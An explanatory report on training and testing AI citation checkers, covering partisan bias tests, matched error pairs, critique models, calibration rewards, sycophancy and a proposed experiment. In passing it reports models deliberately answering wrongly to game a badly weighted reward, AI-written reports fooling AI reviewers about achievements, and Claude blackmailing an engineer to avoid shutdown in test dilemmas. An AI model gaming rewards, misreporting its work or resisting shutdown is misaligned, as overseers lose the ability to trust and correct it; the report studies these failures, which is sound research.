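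Hubeny and colleagues measured this kind of bias in 274 American Democrats and Republicans. Each participant judged 80 headlines, 20 for each combination of true or false and pro-Democrat or pro-Republican. The researchers calculated each person's *c* separately for headlines that favored their own party and headlines that favored the other. The difference, which they call myside bias, averaged 0.66, while the participants' average *d′* was only 0.52. A second study used the same method for claims about COVID-19 vaccines.

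Partisan bias more often makes people reject true claims than accept false ones, according to the John Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image*, which summarizes a paper by Gawronski, Nahon and Ng. A partisan citation checker might therefore mainly raise false alarms about sound citations from the other side.

To test a checker on arguments about AI risk, researchers could write mirrored claims about the same source and put the same flaw in both. Suppose that in an invented survey of robotics engineers, 48 percent expect AI to cause a major disaster by 2050 and 52 percent do not:

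| | For AI risk | Against AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 48 percent of surveyed robotics engineers expect a major AI disaster by 2050. | 52 percent of surveyed robotics engineers do not expect a major AI disaster by 2050. |
| Flawed | 48 percent of scientists expect a major AI disaster by 2050. | 52 percent of scientists do not expect a major AI disaster by 2050. |

The checker should judge each claim in a separate session, so that it can't notice the symmetry. People with different views on AI risk should first confirm that the flaws are equally serious on both sides. The researchers then calculate *H*, *F*, *d′* and *c* for each side. A biased checker might produce these results:

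| Arguments | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For AI risk | 0.70 | 0.05 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| Against AI risk | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.12 | −0.22 |

This checker is equally skilled on both sides but much stricter with arguments against AI risk. The test needs sound claims as well as faulty ones, because without them a higher hit rate on one side could mean that the checker understands those arguments better. Comparing flag rates on published texts would not show bias, since one side may cite its sources less accurately.

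Some researchers defend myside bias in judgments of truth because people with good reasons for their views may reasonably demand more evidence before accepting a headline that conflicts with those views. This defense is much weaker for a citation checker, which has the source and only needs to judge whether it supports the claim.

The test needs many claims to detect a moderate bias. Suppose a checker catches 80 percent of the flawed claims on one side and 70 percent on the other. With 100 flawed claims per side, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −2 to 22 percentage points, so the checker could still be fair. With 400 per side, it runs from 4 to 16 points. Analyzing the claims as matched pairs could narrow these intervals, because both claims in a pair should be about equally difficult.

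## Training AI assistants to flag unsupported citations

Training can make a language model better at finding errors in a text, but nobody seems to have shown that it can teach an assistant to judge citations well on subjects it wasn't trained on. Developers can train the model on labeled examples, train it to write critiques, or reward it for giving accurate probabilities or for quoting the passage that determines whether the source supports the claim.

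### Training on matched pairs

In supervised training, a developer gives the model many examples with the right answers and adjusts it so that those answers become more likely. For citations, the examples can come in matched pairs:

1. Take a claim and a source that human judges agree supports it.
2. Change one detail so that the source no longer supports the claim.
3. Train the model on both versions, with the answer "supported" for one and "unsupported" for the other.
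4. Keep some pairs out of training and test the model on them.

The two versions share a topic and nearly all their words, so a model can't tell them apart by matching keywords. The untrained Qwen model tried to do this with a claim about infant deaths. A model that passes or flags every example gets only half of them right.

A number is the easiest detail to change. If a source reports 15 percent, a program can change that to 45 percent and leave the claim as it is. The program has to change the number everywhere in the source, or a table may still support the claim. The model may also have been trained on the original paper and answer from memory.

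Not all errors involve numbers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a study of AI peer review, also introduced errors by reversing trends and strengthening claims. For example, it changed "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods". Training pairs for texts on AI risk should also include errors that drop conditions and errors that widen populations, such as changing "authors at two conferences" to "AI researchers".

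A model trained on inserted errors may learn to recognize clumsy editing. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI reviewers on contradictions that a language model had inserted into papers. Human raters looked at 50 of these and found that 34 percent didn't fit the neighboring sentences. Every AI reviewer did worse on real mistakes than on inserted ones.

Training on real errors avoids this problem, but few labeled examples exist. Huang and colleagues had only 222 real citations for training and testing. Their trained Qwen model had an F1 of 0.19 for finding wrong citations in the test set, and only 0.18 on the citations it had trained on. The model never learned to recognize the errors even in its training examples, so overfitting doesn't explain its poor test score. Perhaps the abstracts it received often lacked the detail needed to judge the claims.

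### Training models to write critiques

A critique is more useful to an author than a bare verdict because it explains what is wrong. In an early experiment close to citation checking, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to find flaws in summaries of a passage, as described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. People wrote critiques of summaries and judged whether summaries had flaws and whether the models' critiques were helpful. The researchers then trained a single model on these human examples to do all three tasks. One critique pointed out that a story was set in a video game, not in a medieval kingdom as the summary had said.

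People who saw the model's critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people who worked alone. But the models seemed to detect some flaws that they couldn't put into words, and this gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models. A citation checker with the same weakness might correctly flag a citation but give a wrong reason, and the author would then dismiss the flag.

OpenAI applied the idea to computer code two years later. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT as follows:

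1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug.
2. They tried to make the bugs hard enough that an existing AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.
3. They ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing where the bug was.
4. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings.
5. CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

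CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. On code with natural errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones 63 percent of the time.

It also invented more bugs than the human reviewers did. In general, the critics that caught more real bugs also invented more. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating many critiques and giving each a bonus for every comment it contained. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that caught more real bugs but also invented more.

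That adjustment only changes how strict the critic is, but the training also seems to have improved its skill. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural errors than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training. Models trained only on critiques of code without inserted bugs did much worse, probably because raters agreed less about which critique was best when they had no known bug to look for.

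Newer models still over-flag, but how much depends on what they are checking. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (November 2026) had AI systems review 15 unaltered papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. For most systems, a panel judged fewer than 10 percent of the flags to be clearly false. But when the most advanced models flagged errors in mathematics, 30 percent of the flags were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning, compared with 3 percent of flags about general issues.

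These percentages are shares of flags, so they don't show how many sound statements the systems flagged. They can also rise when a system raises fewer false flags. With a more structured prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 raised 9 false flags on the machine-learning papers, down from 12, but its total number of flags fell from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9 to 13 percent.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

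A checker that gives probabilities lets each user decide how much suspicion justifies a closer look. Training can reward it for stating them accurately. Let *p* be the checker's stated probability that a citation is bad, and let *y* be 1 if the citation turns out to be bad and 0 if it is sound. The reward is −(*p* − *y*)². If the true probability is *q*, the average reward is

−[*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²] = −(*p* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*)

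Only the first term on the right depends on *p*, and it is highest when *p* equals *q*. If a citation has a 30 percent chance of being bad, a checker scores −0.21 on average by stating 30 percent, −0.30 by stating 0 percent, and −0.70 by stating 100 percent.

A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and this one is the Brier score with a minus sign. A reward equal to minus the distance between *p* and *y* lacks the property. In the same example, it would be highest on average at *p* = 0, so it would train the checker to express no doubt about any citation that is more likely sound than bad.

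The reward also favors checkers that can tell bad citations from good ones. If 15 percent of citations are bad, a checker that gives every citation a 15 percent chance of being bad is accurate on average but useless. Its average reward is −0.13, compared with 0 for a checker that assigns 100 percent to every bad citation and 0 percent to every good one.

Developers often reward models only for correct answers, which doesn't penalize confident wrong guesses. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) instead gave a model 1 point for each correct answer and subtracted the Brier score of its confidence in every answer, right or wrong. On questions like those in training, the model's calibration error, the average gap between how confident it is and how often it is right, was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correctness. The two models had about the same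 accuracy, at 62 and 63 percent respectively.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the reward gives the Brier score too much weight relative to correctness, a model can do better by answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose the Brier score has weight *k*. A model that is right with probability *c* and reports that confidence gets *c* − *kc*(1 − *c*) on average. With *k* = 1 this is *c*², which is never negative. With *k* = 2 it is 2*c*² − *c*, which is negative whenever *c* is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets 0, so with *k* = 2 the model does better by giving one whenever it would probably get the question wrong.

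Tan and colleagues found this behavior in a small Qwen model. These are its shares of correct answers on one set of questions:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness minus the Brier score | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

By the end of training with a badly balanced reward, the model sometimes just answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

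When the Brier score is the only reward, a citation checker that gives a verdict and its confidence in that verdict could call a sound citation "unsupported", state a confidence of 0 and get the full reward. A checker that outputs only the probability that a citation is bad can't do this, because its output doesn't affect whether the citation is bad.

Researchers are still refining these rewards. For example, *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning, before its final answer.

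### Rewarding a quotation or an admission

A checker should also show which passage it relied on, because a page number isn't enough. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of facts taken from documents and asked a language model to check the table against the documents. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed all 40 cells filled with entries from the wrong row or column, and gave page numbers for them.

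A quotation is harder to fake, so the reward could have three parts:

- **Exact wording:** The quoted passage appears word for word in the source.
- **Right passage:** It overlaps with the passage that human judges marked as deciding the question.
- **Right verdict:** The checker's verdict matches the human label.

An AI assistant checking a citation should quote the passage that settles whether the source supports the claim. Requiring just any quotation isn't enough, because the assistant could copy any sentence from the source. If the source doesn't support the claim, there may be no passage that settles the question, and the assistant should quote the one that comes closest.

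Developers can teach a checker to report that it couldn't read a source by leaving the source, or the deciding passage, out of some training examples. Damani and colleagues did something similar with a dataset that normally supplied two relevant paragraphs with each question. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples.

A checker must earn less for admitting that it doesn't know than for giving a correct verdict, or it will never give a verdict. Tan and colleagues describe a scheme by Kalai and others that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. With *t* = 0.8, a wrong verdict loses 4 points. A checker that is 70 percent sure would lose 0.5 points on average by answering, so it should admit that it doesn't know.

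This still doesn't distinguish a checker that couldn't open the source from one that read it and was unsure. Tan and colleagues leave open the related question of whether a model that lacks information should say so with full confidence or give its best guess with almost no confidence. For citations, the first option seems better because the author then knows to find the source.

### Sycophancy and over-correction

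Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. A sycophantic checker might approve every citation in a post because the author seems proud of it.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains one way that training can make assistants accept a user's premise even when it is false. Many assistants learn from people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer answers that accept the user's premise, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and further training makes the assistant agree more.

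Sycophancy can also spread through data that looks harmless. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used pairs of answers from two models to train other models to prefer one model's answers to the other's. The more sycophantic the preferred model was relative to the other, the more sycophantic the trained model became, even though no example contained explicit sycophantic agreement. Filtering didn't help unless it removed a large part of the data. A developer who trains a citation checker on such pairs could therefore accidentally make it more sycophantic if the preferred answers come from the more sycophantic model.

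Confident writing can mislead AI reviewers. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, AI systems sometimes write reports that convince AI reviewers they have achieved something when they haven't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact kind of cheating. These are one researcher's observations, not a controlled test, but essays that cite badly can also be confident and well written, so they might mislead an assistant checking their citations.

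Training against agreement can cause the opposite problem. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested whether models changed their answers when a user or a more credible source suggested a different one. Half of the suggestions were correct. These are the results for two recent Anthropic models:

| Model | Accepted the user's suggestion | Accepted the credible source's suggestion |
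|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected most suggestions from the credible source. A model that accepted only the correct suggestions would have scored 50 percent in both columns. Among the other models, those that resisted users more also tended to learn less from good sources.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that methods for reducing sycophancy often made models less likely to revise an answer when the user offered real evidence. Training for both goals didn't reliably solve this. Sycophancy and updating on evidence seem to depend partly on the same model components, though the overlap varied between models and tasks.

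Training may be able to reduce sycophancy without making models reject as many valid corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had a user tentatively suggest the right answer. Models trained with the paper's method, which also reduced sycophancy, accepted 65 to 80 percent of these corrections.

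A single rate of changed answers can't fully measure how a model responds to a user's opinion. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses a benchmark that counts changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) adds that a model may change its answer less often just because it was more certain initially. In that study, training affected this initial certainty much more than it affected how far a user's opinion moved the model.

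*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a remedy for sycophancy that would suit citation checking. The developer records the model's answer to a plain question, adds a statement to the question that the user prefers a wrong answer, and trains the model to still give its original answer. But the user always preferred a wrong answer in the paper's dataset, so a model might learn to reject whatever a user suggests.

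Citation checking makes it easier to separate opinion from evidence, because only the text of the source can settle whether a claim is in it. Training examples could include several kinds of user comment:

| The user adds | What the checker should do |
|---|---|
| "I'm sure this citation is fine." | Keep its verdict |
| "This author always exaggerates." | Keep its verdict |
| A genuine passage that the checker missed | Reconsider its verdict |
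| A quotation that isn't in the source | Keep its verdict and report that the quotation is missing |

### Whether the training carries over to new subjects

A developer can't train a checker on every topic, so its skill has to carry over to new ones. The evidence is mixed on whether skill at giving probabilities does. When Damani and colleagues tested their model on six other sets of questions, including trivia, science and mathematics, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. This was still much lower than the 0.40 of the untrained model and the 0.46 of the model trained only to answer correctly.

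*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trained a similar model on trivia and other factual questions, with a reward based only on the Brier score, and then tested it on math problems. The calibration error rose from 0.16 to 0.33, and the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.83 to 0.67.

CriticGPT also worked to some extent outside code, its main subject. McAleese and colleagues used it on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer looked at the example and the critique, and lowered the rating substantially in 24 percent of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" examples. So CriticGPT helped find flawed answers, but most of its flags didn't lead to a much lower rating, and seeing the critique may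 have made some reviewers harsher.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It describes attempts to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The first attempt, training Claude on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas, lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values lowered it to about 3 percent.

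But training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. A much smaller set of examples, in which Claude gave thoughtful advice to *users* with ethical dilemmas, worked as well on the original test and better on an older version of the audit. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons behind good behavior can work better than training on examples of good behavior alone.

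Lindsey (2026), who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

None of this work tested citations, and judging a source is a different task from resisting the temptation to blackmail someone. Still, the work suggests that a high score on test pairs resembling the training pairs would be weak evidence of a general skill, and that each training example should include a reason, such as "The survey covered authors at two conferences, so it doesn't show what AI researchers in general believe."

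Developers already publish general principles that are relevant to citations. In its constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. In its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to be honest and transparent. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on texts about such a document affects what it learns from later examples, so two models with the same later training could end up with different values. A developer could try the same method with texts that explain what it means for a source to support a claim.

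### An experiment to settle the question

An experiment on citations in AI safety arguments would need natural errors, a subject that the training left out, and enough sound citations to measure false alarms. It could work like this:

1. **Training data:** Collect claim-source pairs from medicine, energy, education and history. Add matched pairs with inserted errors, and some examples in which the source is missing.
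2. **Test data:** Draw 1,000 claim-source pairs at random from texts on AI risk and forecasting by many authors. Keep this subject out of the training data entirely.
3. **Labels:** Have two people judge each test pair independently and mark the deciding passage. A third person settles disagreements. The judges should have different views on AI risk.
4. **Training:** Start several copies of the same model. Train one on verdicts alone, one on verdicts with reasons and one with the probability reward. Leave one untrained, but give it the same instructions.
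5. **Pressure:** Repeat part of the test with a user who praises the text, a user who attacks it, and a user who points to a genuine passage.
6. **Measures:** Report the hit rate, the false alarm rate and the calibration error, and how often the checker quotes the right passage. Use mirrored claims to test whether it is equally strict with both sides of the debate.

The test texts should be newer than the model's training data. Otherwise the model might have learned from published corrections that a famous claim, such as the one about superforecasters and intelligence analysts, is wrong.

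If about one in ten of the test citations has a serious error, the sample will contain about 100 bad citations and 900 sound ones. The margin of error would then be about 8 percentage points for a hit rate of 80 percent and about 2 points for a false alarm rate of 10 percent. The sample is therefore big enough to detect a large improvement but not a small one.

The pattern of results would show what the training had taught:

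| Trained model compared with the untrained one | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More hits and no more false alarms on AI risk texts | It learned to judge citations, and the skill carried over |
| More hits and more false alarms | It may only have become stricter |
| Better on inserted errors but not on natural ones | It learned to recognize edited text |
| Better on medicine and energy but not on AI risk | The skill didn't carry over |
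| Better until a user states an opinion | It is still sycophantic |

Labeling would take the most work. If each judgment took 20 minutes, two people would need about 670 hours in total to label the test set, or roughly two months of full-time work each.
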